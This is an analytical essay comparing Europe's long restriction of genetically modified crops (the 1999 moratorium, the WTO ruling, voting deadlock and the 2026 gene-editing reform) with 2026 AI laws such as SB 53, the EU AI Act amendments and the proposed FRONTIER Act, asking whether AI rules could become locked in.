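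Differences in regulation became a trade conflict because a few well-organised groups bore America's losses. Bernauer puts these at several hundred million dollars a year, mostly for seed companies and farmers who exported. He thinks Europeans as a whole may have lost more, but each lost too little to notice. American exporters had a strong reason to press their government to act, and US industry groups later claimed that the moratorium had cost them about $300 million a year. *Seeds, food and trade wars* (2004), which compares opinion polls on both sides of the Atlantic, likewise suggests that public opinion probably did not lead directly to the dispute, and that interest groups for and against GM food made it worse and claimed the public's support.

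### What the trade judges decided

The United States and Canada began proceedings against the EU at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 13 May 2003, and Argentina followed a day later. According to the US trade office's record of the case, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the three governments complained that the EU had stopped approving GM products in October 1998 and had held up 27 specific applications without good reason. They also objected to individual member states' bans on products the EU had already approved, but they did not challenge the EU's approval law itself.

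In findings published on 29 September 2006, a WTO panel concluded that a de facto EU moratorium on approvals had been in force between June 1999 and August 2003, although the EU had denied that one existed. According to InforMEA, an online guide to environmental treaties, five member states or the European Commission, or both, had prevented approvals. WTO rules on food safety and on plant and animal health require governments to complete approval procedures without "undue delay", and the panel held that the EU had broken this rule in general and for 24 of the 27 products. It also ruled against the national bans because the governments had not based them on proper risk assessments.

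The EU's possible defences for the delays were that its existing law was inadequate and that the science was still developing. *WTO Panel Report on the "EC–Biotech" Case* (Oliva and Zarrilli, 2007), a paper for the UN's trade and development body, explains why the panel rejected both. A government may take as long as it reasonably needs to satisfy itself that a product meets its safety requirements. But it can still reach a decision when the science is incomplete, and a right to wait indefinitely would make the rule against delay meaningless. If the EU wanted extra safeguards, it could have attached them to its approvals. The panel judged delays more by the reasons for them than by their length. An application for a GM potato had been pending for over seven years, but the panel did not think the complainants had shown that the delay was undue.

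The WTO panel expressed no opinion on whether GM food was safe, which many people had hoped it would settle, or on whether the EU had chosen too high a level of protection. Telos' *GMO’s, WTO and the EU* points out that the dispute also did not address the EU's right to require approval, or whether GM products are "like" ordinary ones and so deserve the same treatment. The panel's report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), also declines to decide whether the precautionary principle is a general rule of international law. Under that principle, governments need not wait for scientific certainty before guarding against serious harm.

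The ruling changed little in European shops. Trade law could require officials to make decisions, but it could not oblige supermarkets to stock GM food. A spokesman for the EU's trade commissioner said that conditions were by then "fundamentally different" because the EU had resumed approvals (CORDIS, *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*). In January 2008 the United States asked for permission to retaliate, but within weeks the two sides suspended the arbitration, and the American trade office still lists the case as pending. Lieberman and Zito note in *Contested frames* that the panel imposed no sanctions and that GM foods were still hard to find in the EU four years later.

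Bernauer finished his book just as the case began. He correctly expected the dispute to reach the WTO. He also expected the WTO to uphold Europe's rules, partly because it would hesitate to rule against a member powerful enough to ignore the ruling. The EU lost, but on narrow grounds that let it keep its approval system, so his broader warning that a lawsuit would not bring the two sides together has held up well.

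### How caution reached poorer countries

Trade and aid spread European caution about genetically modified crops to much less powerful countries. Bernauer reports that many developing countries refused help with crop biotechnology for fear of losing exports, while European governments and charities were reluctant to offer it. *The Politics of Precaution* (Paarlberg, 2001) examined Kenya, Brazil, India and China. Only China had officially approved commercial planting by 2001. Paarlberg attributed the other three countries' caution more to pressure from foreign campaigners and donors than to scientific evidence, and in some cases this caution went against the wishes of local farmers.

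Zambia is the best-known example. In 2002, drought left much of southern Africa short of food, and the United States sent maize that included GM grain. Zambia's president, Levy Mwanawasa, refused it and called it poison, although millions of Zambians were hungry. His government sent scientists to the United States, Europe and South Africa to investigate, and kept the ban after they reported back. Zambian officials feared that villagers would plant some of the grain, that its genes would spread to local maize, and that Europe would then turn away Zambian produce. They also doubted that Americans' experience of eating GM maize proved it safe for people who ate maize at almost every meal.

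Several neighbouring countries accepted the maize, some on condition that it was milled first so that nobody could plant it. Zambia refused milled maize as well. Fear of contaminated exports cannot easily explain that, because milled maize cannot grow. Worry about health would explain the refusal better. Europe's example may still have influenced the government, but governments have their own reasons to be careful with their people's staple food.

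In *Managing the Agricultural Biotechnology Revolution*, Yagci (2016) attributes GM crop policy in Argentina, Brazil, Turkey and India over the two decades from 1995 mainly to domestic politics. Large farmers' associations usually wanted GM crops, while small farmers and local seed companies wanted guarantees that they would not be worse off. Scientists, activists and officials competed to advise ministers on who would benefit. Sceptics had a good chance of influencing policy where pro-GM producers were divided. Where those producers were strong, sceptics could still help them resist the fees that foreign patent holders wanted to charge.

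Argentina and Brazil fit Yagci's account better than Paarlberg's. Both sell large amounts of soya to Europe, yet Argentina adopted GM beans at once and Brazil eventually did too. Their big growers wanted the beans, and Europe went on buying GM feed. Foreign pressure probably mattered most where local farmers were too weak or divided to resist it. Caution about AI may not spread between countries in the same way, since letting people use a chatbot does not contaminate a country's exports.

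### The race with China

No government believed that falling behind in GM crops would endanger its security. Europe gave up an industry and some farm income, but this did not make it easier to attack or threaten. American policy on AI starts from the opposite belief. Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026) reports Trump's argument that the United States has to beat China in the AI race. Opponents of regulation can use that argument against almost any rule that slows a developer down. Monsanto had no such argument against a European ban on its maize.

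Voters are less convinced than Trump that competing with China should be a priority. Slightly under half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it should be a high priority for AI policy, far fewer than wanted the government to keep AI under human control. But Trump's voters were especially likely to put a lead over other countries first in the Politico poll, so rivalry with China could also become the issue that divides the American parties. A Republican who fears both AI and China has a reason to side with Trump even without trusting AI companies.

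Even rival countries can have a reason to negotiate limits on AI. Europe could keep GM crops out of its fields without other countries' agreement, but a government that fears losing control of AI gains much less by restraining only its own companies, because a dangerous model built elsewhere could still affect its country. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

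Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not explain what these would be, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such commitment in any written statement from the talks. These are statements of intent, and neither government has visibly given up anything to make them, but they are some evidence against the claim that competition leaves no room for limits.

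Britain wants to bring in more countries. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which his government will promote when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to his office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses.

The GM dispute suggests that the wording of such a compact will matter less than what governments do when someone breaks it. In 2003 the complainants had a binding treaty and a panel to apply it, yet they waited more than three years for a ruling that barely changed what Europeans grew or ate. A compact with no comparable procedure would depend on each government believing that its rivals were complying. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises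 international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so slow negotiations could also delay British regulation.

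## How Europe's moratorium hardened into lasting restriction

In 2006 the WTO panel ruled against Europe's delays, but twenty years later European farmers still grow almost no GM crops. One possible reason is regulatory lock-in, in which a rule persists after the opinion or evidence that produced it has changed, because reversing it is burdensome or requires too many parties to agree. Old rules can also persist because people still want them, so establishing lock-in for GM crops requires evidence that Europe's restrictions outlasted the reasons Europeans had for adopting them.

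### A law about method

European law at first regulated GM crops without banning them. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 90/220/EEC* (1990) defined a genetically modified organism as one with genetic changes that do not arise through mating or the natural reshuffling of genes. This kind of regulation is called process-based because the rules depend on how a breeder made a plant rather than on the plant's traits. The directive exempted some older techniques, including mutagenesis, in which breeders expose seeds to radiation or chemicals and keep any useful mutants.

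A company that wanted to sell a GM crop applied to the regulator in one member country with a risk assessment. The regulator had 90 days to reject the application or send it, with a favourable opinion, to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. The Commission circulated it to the other governments, which had 60 days to object. If none did, the first country gave its consent and the product could go on sale throughout the Community. If a government objected and the regulators could not agree, the Commission drafted a decision and put it to a committee of national officials. If the committee did not approve the draft, it went to the Council, where government ministers vote. If the ministers did not act within three months, the Commission had to adopt its own proposal.

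Under the rules, then, deadlock ended in approval. But a government that disliked the result could invoke Article 16, the safeguard clause, which let it provisionally restrict or ban an approved product on its own territory if it had "justifiable reasons" to think the product dangerous. The other governments and the Commission were then supposed to settle the matter within three months.

The first of these national bans came in 1997. Mann (1999), writing for Reuters, reported that Austria, Luxembourg and France had restricted crops that the EU had approved. The EU's scientific committee had found no new evidence to support Austria's ban on two kinds of GM maize, yet the Commission was unlikely to take legal action soon. The Commission did eventually try to get the bans lifted, but environment ministers voted the attempt down in June 2005, according to *Support the Worldwide Fight Against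 GMOs & the WTO*, a page from the anti-GM campaign group GMWatch. So a provisional ban could last for years, even when the EU's scientists had found no new evidence to support it.

### How approvals stopped

Approvals of new GM crops stopped before anyone announced a halt. BioCentury's *Timeline lengthens for GM approvals* (1999) dates the last approval to April 1998. According to CORDIS's *Early action on release of genetically modified organisms*, ministers agreed that December to apply parts of a planned stricter law before passing it. They met again in Luxembourg on 24 and 25 June 1999 and negotiated for more than 20 hours. France and Greece asked for a formal moratorium, and the other ministers refused.

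Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg then issued their own declaration, which the Danish parliament's EU information service published in *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (eu.dk, 1999). They said they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted full rules on labelling and tracing GM products, and they pressed the Commission to draft those rules quickly. They cited the need "to restore public and market confidence".

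Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden signed a milder statement that did not mention suspension. But they said they would not authorise any product until it was shown to have no adverse effect on health or the environment. Taken literally, this condition was harder to meet than the five governments' demand, because the EU could pass labelling rules but no experiment can prove that a product is completely harmless. Only Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither text.

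The five governments had enough votes to block approvals, as they had threatened. The EU's 15 members then shared 87 weighted votes, and an approval needed 62, according to figures in *EU Member States' Voting for Authorizing Genetically Engineered Crops* (Smart, Blum and Wesseler, 2015). France and Italy had 10 votes each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2, for a total of 30. The other ten members had only 57.

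The five governments could prevent a majority for approval, but they could not lawfully block an application this way, because the directive required the Commission to go ahead if ministers failed to decide. In its reply to the French declaration, the Commission acknowledged "a clear legal obligation to pursue the procedures", according to the trade publication BioWorld. Yet it had already put new applications on hold after research suggested that GM plants might endanger a butterfly, The Independent reported. The moratorium therefore depended on the Commission's reluctance as well as on the five governments. Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, told journalists that it would be "a de facto moratorium", although legally the ministers could not call it one (Down To Earth, *Moratorium on GMOS*, 1999).

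Sources date the moratorium differently because no official act started or ended it. The United States and Canada counted from October 1998, by which time approvals had stopped. The WTO panel counted from June 1999, the month of the declaration, to August 2003. According to USTR's record, the WTO set up the panel in August 2003, and the panel had to decide whether a moratorium existed at that point. The date is often mistaken for the end of the moratorium. Smart and colleagues give 1998 to 2004, since the EU approved its next GM product in 2004.

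### Stricter rules and the same deadlock

The European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted the stricter law, *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), in March 2001. It replaced the 1990 directive in October 2002 and is still in force in amended form. It required risk assessments to consider indirect and delayed effects as well as direct and immediate ones, as the minister Michael Meacher had told the British Parliament when governments agreed on the outline (Hansard (1999)). Approvals did not resume, however, because the five governments had also demanded labelling and tracing.

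Two regulations met that demand in 2003. One created a single EU procedure for GM food and feed, and required labels even on ingredients such as refined oil, which may contain no detectable modified DNA. The other required companies to pass on records so that officials could trace GM products through the supply chain. Food with accidental traces of an approved GM crop needs no label if the traces make up no more than 0.9% of an ingredient.

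The new procedure separated scientific advice from the political decision. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), created in 2002, assesses a crop's safety, and the Commission then drafts a decision for national officials to vote on. Governments do not have to accept EFSA's conclusions when they vote. If the officials neither approve nor reject the draft, it goes to an appeal committee of government representatives, a role once held by the Council. *Constructing a Transnational Policy Paradigm in the European Union* interprets the EU's rules as a synthesis of two rival positions. Opponents of GM crops had argued that the risks were new and that the public should have more say, while supporters had argued that scientists could identify the risks.

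Smart and colleagues examined 61 ballots in the first committee between 2003 and 2015, and 57 at the higher level, all on crops that EFSA had judged favourably. Governments reached the majority needed for approval once in the first committee and never at the higher level. The best predictor of a vote was the country casting it. It made no apparent difference whether the crop was maize or rapeseed, whether it resisted insects or weedkiller, or how it would be used. If governments had been weighing the evidence on each product, some of these characteristics should have mattered.

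### How 23 governments can lose a vote

Under the current voting rules, approval requires a "qualified majority". At least 55% of governments (15 of 27) must vote in favour, and their countries must contain at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention counts towards neither total, so it hinders approval as much as a vote against.

Suppose 23 governments vote to approve a GM maize, Austria and Hungary vote against it, and Germany and France abstain. The population shares below come from *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (Council of the European Union, 2025), which sets the official figures for 2026.

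| Vote on the imaginary maize | Governments | Share of EU population |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 23 | 62.21% |
| Against (Austria, Hungary) | 2 | 4.14% |
| Abstaining (Germany, France) | 2 | 33.65% |
| Needed to approve or reject | 15 | 65% |

Although 85% of governments support the maize, it is not approved because their countries' share of the population is 2.79 percentage points below the threshold. Rejection requires the same double majority of governments and population, which the two opponents lack, so the official result is "no opinion".

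A small country can decide such a vote. If Hungary switched to supporting the maize, Germany, France and Austria would still represent 35.68% of the EU's population, but the maize would pass because blocking a proposal takes at least four governments. If Malta, with only 0.13% of the population, then withdrew its support, the maize would fail again.

Real votes have been less favourable to GM crops than this one. CAP Reform's *GMO decision-making and the potential impact of Brexit* (2017) describes the case of maize 1507, an insect-resistant variety that the seed company Pioneer first submitted for cultivation approval in 2001. EFSA's experts gave a favourable opinion in 2005 and repeated it several times. In February 2014, five governments voted in favour and 19 against, and in January 2017, eight voted in favour and 13 against. Both results counted as "no opinion" because neither side had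 a qualified majority. Pioneer had won two cases in the European courts over the Commission's failure to follow the approval procedure, but farmers still cannot grow the maize.

Smart and colleagues counted 61 GM crops with EU approval for import and processing by 2015 but only one for cultivation, whereas the United States had approved 115 for cultivation. Deadlock alone cannot explain the gap between EU import and cultivation approvals, because the same divided governments vote on both kinds of application. When the appeal committee also gives no opinion, the Commission may approve the crop itself. It regularly does so for imports, and it has been far more willing to let in feed that Europe's livestock farmers need than to authorise planting that many governments don't want.

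Even import approvals are politically contentious. Jean-Claude Juncker, who became the Commission's president in 2014, thought it wrong that the law forced his officials to authorise GM imports against the wishes of most governments. The European Parliament objected to 36 draft authorisations between December 2015 and May 2019, 32 of them for imported crops, according to *Thirty six objections and counting* (2019), by the Parliament's Greens/EFA group. These objections did not bind the Commission. In February 2017 it proposed changing the voting procedure, partly because of the repeated deadlock over GM crops (Mühlböck and Tosun, 2017, *How EU member states have tried (and failed) to reach agreement*). The population test that the imaginary maize fails is still in place.

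### Letting each country choose

The Commission hoped governments would stop blocking each other if each could keep GM crops out of its own fields. But this change also needed a qualified majority. France, Germany, Britain and Belgium held it up in June 2012, according to Greens/EFA's *Letter to Commissioner Dalli* (2012). They had 99 of 345 votes under the weights then in force, and 91 were enough to block. So a minority could stop governments from loosening the system even when the proposal let every country stay as strict as it liked.

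The opt-out became law in 2015. A government can now refuse an approved GM crop for reasons such as farming policy or land use, without showing that the crop is dangerous. Nineteen countries soon excluded GM crops from all or part of their territory.

The effect on voting was modest. Between the two votes on maize 1507, four governments moved from opposition to support and three from opposition to abstention, while Sweden went the other way. Many governments that had protected their own farmland still would not let their neighbours plant the maize. They may have worried about pollen and seed crossing borders, or about explaining a vote for GM crops to their voters.

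Europe's GM restrictions then spread to gene editing, which hardly existed when they were written. Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place, often without leaving foreign DNA in the plant. Researchers first used CRISPR, now the best-known editing tool, in crops in 2013. The Confédération Paysanne, the French farmers' group that had fought GM crops in the 1990s, argued in court that gene-edited plants should come under the GM rules. The European Court of Justice agreed in July 2018, holding that the rules' exemption for mutagenesis covers only methods with a long record of safe use, a phrase that goes back to the preamble of the 1990 directive.

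After the ruling, a plant with one deliberate change needed full authorisation, while a plant with many random mutations from radiation needed none. The judges were interpreting a law that classified plants by method, not comparing the dangers of the two plants. The legislators who chose that approach in 1990 could not have considered CRISPR. This is the clearest sign of lock-in in the history, because an old rule determined how a new technology would be treated before legislators had decided what they thought of it.

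### Interests or culture

In *Technological revolution meets policy and the market*, Bernauer and Meins (2003) explain why Europe restricted GM crops and the United States did not, emphasising how well each side could organise. Their explanation also bears on why the difference lasted. Theories of regulation usually predict that industry will beat consumers, because a few companies with a lot to lose can work together more easily than millions of shoppers who each have little at stake. In Europe the opposite happened, because public outrage strengthened the campaigners and divided the industry, and the EU's several levels of government gave opponents more officials to lobby. In the United States the industry stayed united, and opponents had little access to the federal agencies that made the decisions.

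Bernauer argued in 2003 that the EU was unlikely to relax its rules on GM crops over the next few years, because a minority of governments could block any change and food companies had strong reasons to avoid products that would need a GM label. His forecast has held for more than two decades for the crops he was writing about.

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and politics at Harvard, doubts that interests explain so much. In *Trading Uncertainties* (2008), she points out that countries did not take a consistent line on biotechnology. Britain was permissive about embryo research, but its public was especially hostile to GM crops. Germany was cautious about both. Americans accepted GM crops with little argument but fought for years over stem cells. She attributes these patterns to political culture, by which she means settled expectations about who should bear the risks of innovation,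 how governments should use experts, and what sort of proof officials owe the public. She calls the last of these a country's "civic epistemology".

In the United States, leading molecular biologists presented genetic engineering as precise and predictable, and regulators concluded that they needed to examine only the resulting products. That suited a country that tends to leave new goods to the market. British governments also promoted biotechnology, but their health service would have to treat anyone injured by a failed innovation, so they had more reason to worry about the process itself. British citizens also expected evidence they could see for themselves, which helps explain the large field trials. Germans remembered scientists serving abusive governments, and their regulators considered whether an alliance of science, industry and the state might itself be dangerous. Jasanoff calls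 this concern a "programme" view of biotechnology.

*Regulating genetically modified food* (Wohlers, 2016) offers a simpler cultural explanation, that Americans and Canadians tolerate uncertainty better than Europeans do. Such explanations can easily become circular, with Europe's strict laws serving as the main evidence for the dislike of uncertainty that is supposed to explain them. Wohlers reduces this problem by using opinion polls as well as policy documents, but the polls may partly reflect years of public argument about those same laws.

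Each account explains something the other struggles to explain. A general European wariness of genetic engineering should have extended to animal feed, yet Europe imports large amounts of GM soya. Bernauer and Meins can explain this more easily, since livestock farmers wanted the feed and campaigners had little to boycott when meat from animals raised on it wasn't labelled. Jasanoff's account better explains why Europe chose process-based rules in 1990. That was six years before GM soya arrived and the supermarket campaigns began, so the outrage of the late 1990s cannot have caused the choice. But culture changes slowly, and European and American policies had been similar in the mid-1980s, so culture doesn't explain why they diverged when they did.

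A combination of the two accounts seems more plausible than either alone. In *Governing Agricultural Biotechnologies in the United States, the United Kingdom, and Germany*, Ely, Friedrich and colleagues (2022) follow the three countries from 1986 to 2021 and add what they call opportunity structures, the changing legal and political openings through which people can contest a technology. They argue that the 1990 directive was one such opening. It treated GM organisms as a separate and uncertain category, so later arguments about biotechnology took place on those terms. On this view, culture may have helped produce the law, which then strengthened the groups that Bernauer and Meins describe.

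### The American rule lasted too

The United States has kept its original approach for about as long as Europe has kept its own. Ely and colleagues find that American regulators have largely maintained product-based rules, which depend on a crop's properties, and have extended them to gene editing. The approach survived several expensive episodes in which unapproved GM material got into other crops or food, although Jasanoff notes that these episodes eventually led to stricter controls.

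Americans' stated opinion of genetically modified crops also seems to have become less favourable since the mid-1990s, while the American rule stayed the same. However, surveys have asked different questions over the years, and many Americans may have no firm view. If less favourable poll answers were enough to prove lock-in, the permissive American rule might count as locked in as easily as the restrictive European one.

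Failed attempts to reverse a policy are better evidence that it resists change than its survival alone. Few American politicians have tried to replace product-based regulation, so its survival is weak evidence of how hard that would be. Europe's system does seem to resist change. Companies applied for approvals and sued, EFSA issued favourable opinions, and the Commission tried to lift national bans and change the voting procedure, but the approved area of GM crops hardly grew.

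### What happened to European opinion

Reported concern about GM food was 63% in 2005 and 27% in 2019, according to the Eurobarometer, the EU's opinion survey. Cultivation stayed negligible throughout. The survey is the usual evidence that Europe's restrictions outlived public concern, and Etzioni relies on it when he argues that the controversy faded.

These two figures are not comparable, because the question changed. In 2005 interviewers listed possible food risks and asked how worried people were about each one. In 2019 they asked people to pick out the topics that concerned them most. Someone who was fairly worried about GM food, but more worried about pesticides and antibiotics, would have counted as concerned in 2005 but could easily have been left out of the total in 2019. Part of the fall must come from the new format, but nobody can say how much without asking the same people both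 questions.

The later figures measure priorities more than acceptance. In 2022, 26% of Europeans chose GM ingredients as a concern, almost the same as in 2019, and 8% chose gene editing. So GM food is no longer near the top of most people's worries. But the restriction may have helped to calm the public. People can rank GM food low because none is on sale, and they might worry again if an approval put some on the shelves.

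The five governments' declaration is a better test than the polls. They asked for rules on labelling and tracing, and had them by the end of 2003. If those rules had been their whole reason for stopping approvals, planting should then have expanded. Instead, the EU authorised only one more crop for cultivation, the Amflora potato, which soon disappeared. The governments had also wanted to restore public confidence, but labels did not do that. Most food companies removed GM ingredients to avoid having to label their products.

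Some of the restriction is also too recent to be left over from the 1990s. The governments that opted out in 2015 made a new decision, and could have done nothing if they had lost interest. Either they still opposed GM crops or they thought their voters and farmers did. Their bans were therefore not locked in by earlier decisions, even if they had the same effect as older bans.

The lock-in explanation is more convincing for the EU as a whole. The 1990 definition and the rules for approving each crop survived changes of government and new scientific advice, and a minority could block their relaxation. Restriction also left fewer people who might press for reform. Smart and colleagues write that biotechnology companies moved research to countries where they had a better chance of selling the results. Few European farmers had GM crops to defend, and no food company had built a brand on them.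 A government that approved a new variety would have immediately angered opponents of GM crops, while the firms and growers that stood to benefit were mostly elsewhere.

*A Regulatory Gridlock*, by Wesseler, Smart and Blum, reports a slow trend towards more favourable votes, which it describes as a persistent but slightly weakening gridlock. At that pace, a qualified majority for any particular crop might have taken a very long time, and the 2026 reform came about in another way.

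### What the 2026 reform changed

The Commission proposed separate rules for gene-edited plants in 2023. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved the governments' version without amendment. Under the EU treaties, that was enough to adopt it (Council of the European Union, *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading*, 2026). The parliaments of Cyprus and Hungary, which had no veto, had objected that the EU should leave the matter to its member states.

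The regulation divides gene-edited plants into two categories, set out in the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026). Category 1 plants have small changes that conventional breeding could match, and they are exempt from the GM rules. Their developers must apply to have this status verified, supply evidence linking the genetic change to the intended trait, and declare any relevant patents. Varieties go into a public database and seed bags carry a label so that farmers know what they are planting, but food from these plants needs no GM label. The authorities can still take emergency measures if a plant turns out to be dangerous.

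Category 2 covers all other gene-edited plants. They need a risk assessment, an authorisation, tracing and a label, and national governments can ban their cultivation even after the EU has approved them. A plant that tolerates herbicides or makes a known insecticidal substance is in category 2 however small the genetic change. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category, though unavoidable traces of category 1 plants will not breach the organic rules.

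This moves partly towards the American approach, since the excluded traits are properties of the product. Under the old law, two identical plants could face different rules because breeders had made them by different methods. Now an edited plant that matches a conventional one can face nearly the same rules, unless it has one of the two traits that dominated the first generation of GM crops.

Reformers had advantages that earlier supporters of GM crops had lacked. They needed to win only one vote on a general law, after which officials could verify category 1 plants without asking governments to approve each one. The old procedure had required a new majority for every crop, and supporters almost never found one. A single law also let negotiators trade concessions. Opponents kept the restrictions on herbicide-tolerant and insecticidal plants, organic producers kept their ban, and governments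 worried about patents got a code of conduct, an expert group and a promise of further study.

The old rule had also become difficult to enforce. Inspectors can detect a conventional GM crop by its foreign DNA, but Ely and colleagues note that some edited plants are indistinguishable from plants that mutated naturally or were bred by older methods. The 2018 ruling had therefore committed Europe to regulating plants that laboratories might be unable to identify. The public also seemed to be paying little attention, since only 8% named gene editing as a concern in 2022.

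These conditions were all present together, so it is unclear which were necessary for the reform. The reform shows that a restriction can be hard to reverse without being permanent, and that legislators may find it easier to exempt a new product than to readmit an old one. A herbicide-tolerant soybean still needs an authorisation and a label in the EU, and any of the 27 national governments can still ban its cultivation.

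## Whether restrictions on AI could become locked in

Four features made Europe's rules on GM crops hard to undo. Companies needed permission before selling or planting a crop, a minority of governments could withhold it, the rules depended on how breeders had made a plant, and some groups, such as organic growers, gained from the restriction. The AI laws of December 2026 share some of these features, but they rarely require permission before sale, so a hostile minority usually has no approval to withhold.

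### Disclosure instead of approval

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish similar frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

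None of these laws requires a developer to wait for official approval. If California's regulators ignored every document they received, every model would stay on sale. Officials therefore cannot create a de facto moratorium by failing to decide, as they could with GM maize, which farmers could not plant while the application was ignored. A state could still halt a model by passing a new law, but its legislators would have to do so openly and probably defend the law in court.

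Europe's AI Act comes closer to the GM rules. It bans some practices and imposes duties on "high-risk" systems in fields including biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A high-risk system must be checked against the Act's requirements before it goes on the market, but sellers of most stand-alone systems do the checking themselves, and governments do not vote on each product.

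The Act has a counterpart to the clause that Austria used against GM maize. A national authority can provisionally ban a high-risk system that breaks the rules, and the ban stands if neither the Commission nor another country's authority objects within three months. This could produce some long-lasting national bans, but each would cover only a particular system. The Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so hostile governments have no vote in which they could block a model.

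| Law | Permission before sale | What brings a product under the rules | Who could loosen them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on GM crops | Yes, for every crop | How breeders made it | EU governments and the European Parliament |
| EU AI Act | No, but sellers of high-risk systems must first show that they comply | What the system is for, or how powerful a general-purpose model is | EU governments and the European Parliament |
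| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | Computing used in training, and the developer's size | Each state's own legislature and governor, or Congress |

### Europe amended its AI law within two years

The AI Act has already proved easier to amend than the GM rules, although both need the same kind of majority to change. On 24 July 2026 the EU published Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It made the first formal amendments to the Act since its adoption in June 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

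The main change delayed the duties on high-risk AI systems. The duties on stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those on systems built into products such as toys will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the duties began. The need for a delay had emerged only in the autumn of 2025, whereas almost eight years passed between the court ruling that put gene-edited plants under the GM rules and the reform that took some of them out.

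Part of the difference lies in the consequences of deadlock. When governments deadlocked over a GM crop, it stayed off the market, which suited its opponents. Deadlock over the omnibus would have left companies across Europe with duties they had no agreed way of meeting, so even a government that wanted strict rules could see a case for delay. European businesses also sell and use a great deal of AI, so the firms asking for relief had employees and customers in every member state.

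The amendments also tightened the law in places. From 2 December 2026, they ban AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS. Cuatrecasas and other law firms treat the delay as the most important change, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a larger enforcement role for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. As with gene editing, supporters of looser rules made concessions to their opponents.

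A postponement is weaker evidence against lock-in than a repeal would be. Legislators kept the high-risk category and most of the duties, and changed mainly the dates. If companies still lack usable standards in late 2027, the EU will have to either delay again or impose duties that many companies cannot meet.

### Rules that depend on computing power

Most AI rules depend on what a system does or how it is used. The exception is the compute threshold, which applies extra rules to a model if its developer used more than a set amount of computation to train it. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as much. Like the GM directive of 1990, a compute threshold is based on how a product was made, so two models with the same abilities can face different rules.

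The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill in Congress, also uses a threshold of 10^26. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July. The bill counts fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. It also exempts smaller companies from many of its duties. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion.

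Officials would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, but they could only raise them. Suppose that training a model that could help someone make a biological weapon takes 3 × 10^26 operations this year, and that better methods cut this by two-thirds by next year. Training the same model would then take 10^26 operations, which is not above the threshold. The model would be just as dangerous, but it would no longer count as a frontier model, and officials could not lower the threshold to cover it.

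GM law had the opposite fault, because its 1990 definition became too strict as breeding methods improved. A fixed compute threshold can also become too strict if ordinary models grow past it, but the power to raise the threshold addresses this. The bill has no remedy if the threshold becomes too loose. Europe's law is more flexible because the Commission can raise or lower its threshold and can designate a powerful model that falls below it.

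A badly placed threshold also does less damage in current AI law than in GM law. A plant that was wrongly caught by the GM definition needed an authorisation that it would probably never get, whereas a badly placed compute threshold gives some models unnecessary paperwork and exempts others that should have it.

### Halts that expire

Some American proposals would let the government stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary of commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model doing something such as helping with a weapon of mass destruction or escaping its developer's control.

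The secretary could issue a provisional order quickly, and without warning in an emergency. It would lapse after 45 days at most, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. A final order would last for 90 days. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each time would first have to find, based on the facts at that point, that the danger remained.

So a model suspended on 1 March could stay off the market until 15 April under a provisional order, and until 14 July under a final one issued on the last possible day. Keeping it off for a full year would take three renewals. If officials lost interest or could not agree, the model would return to sale when the order expired. Under Europe's GM procedure, by contrast, a crop stayed off the market until it was approved, and a company could wait twenty years for a decision on a maize that the EU's own scientists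 had repeatedly judged safe.

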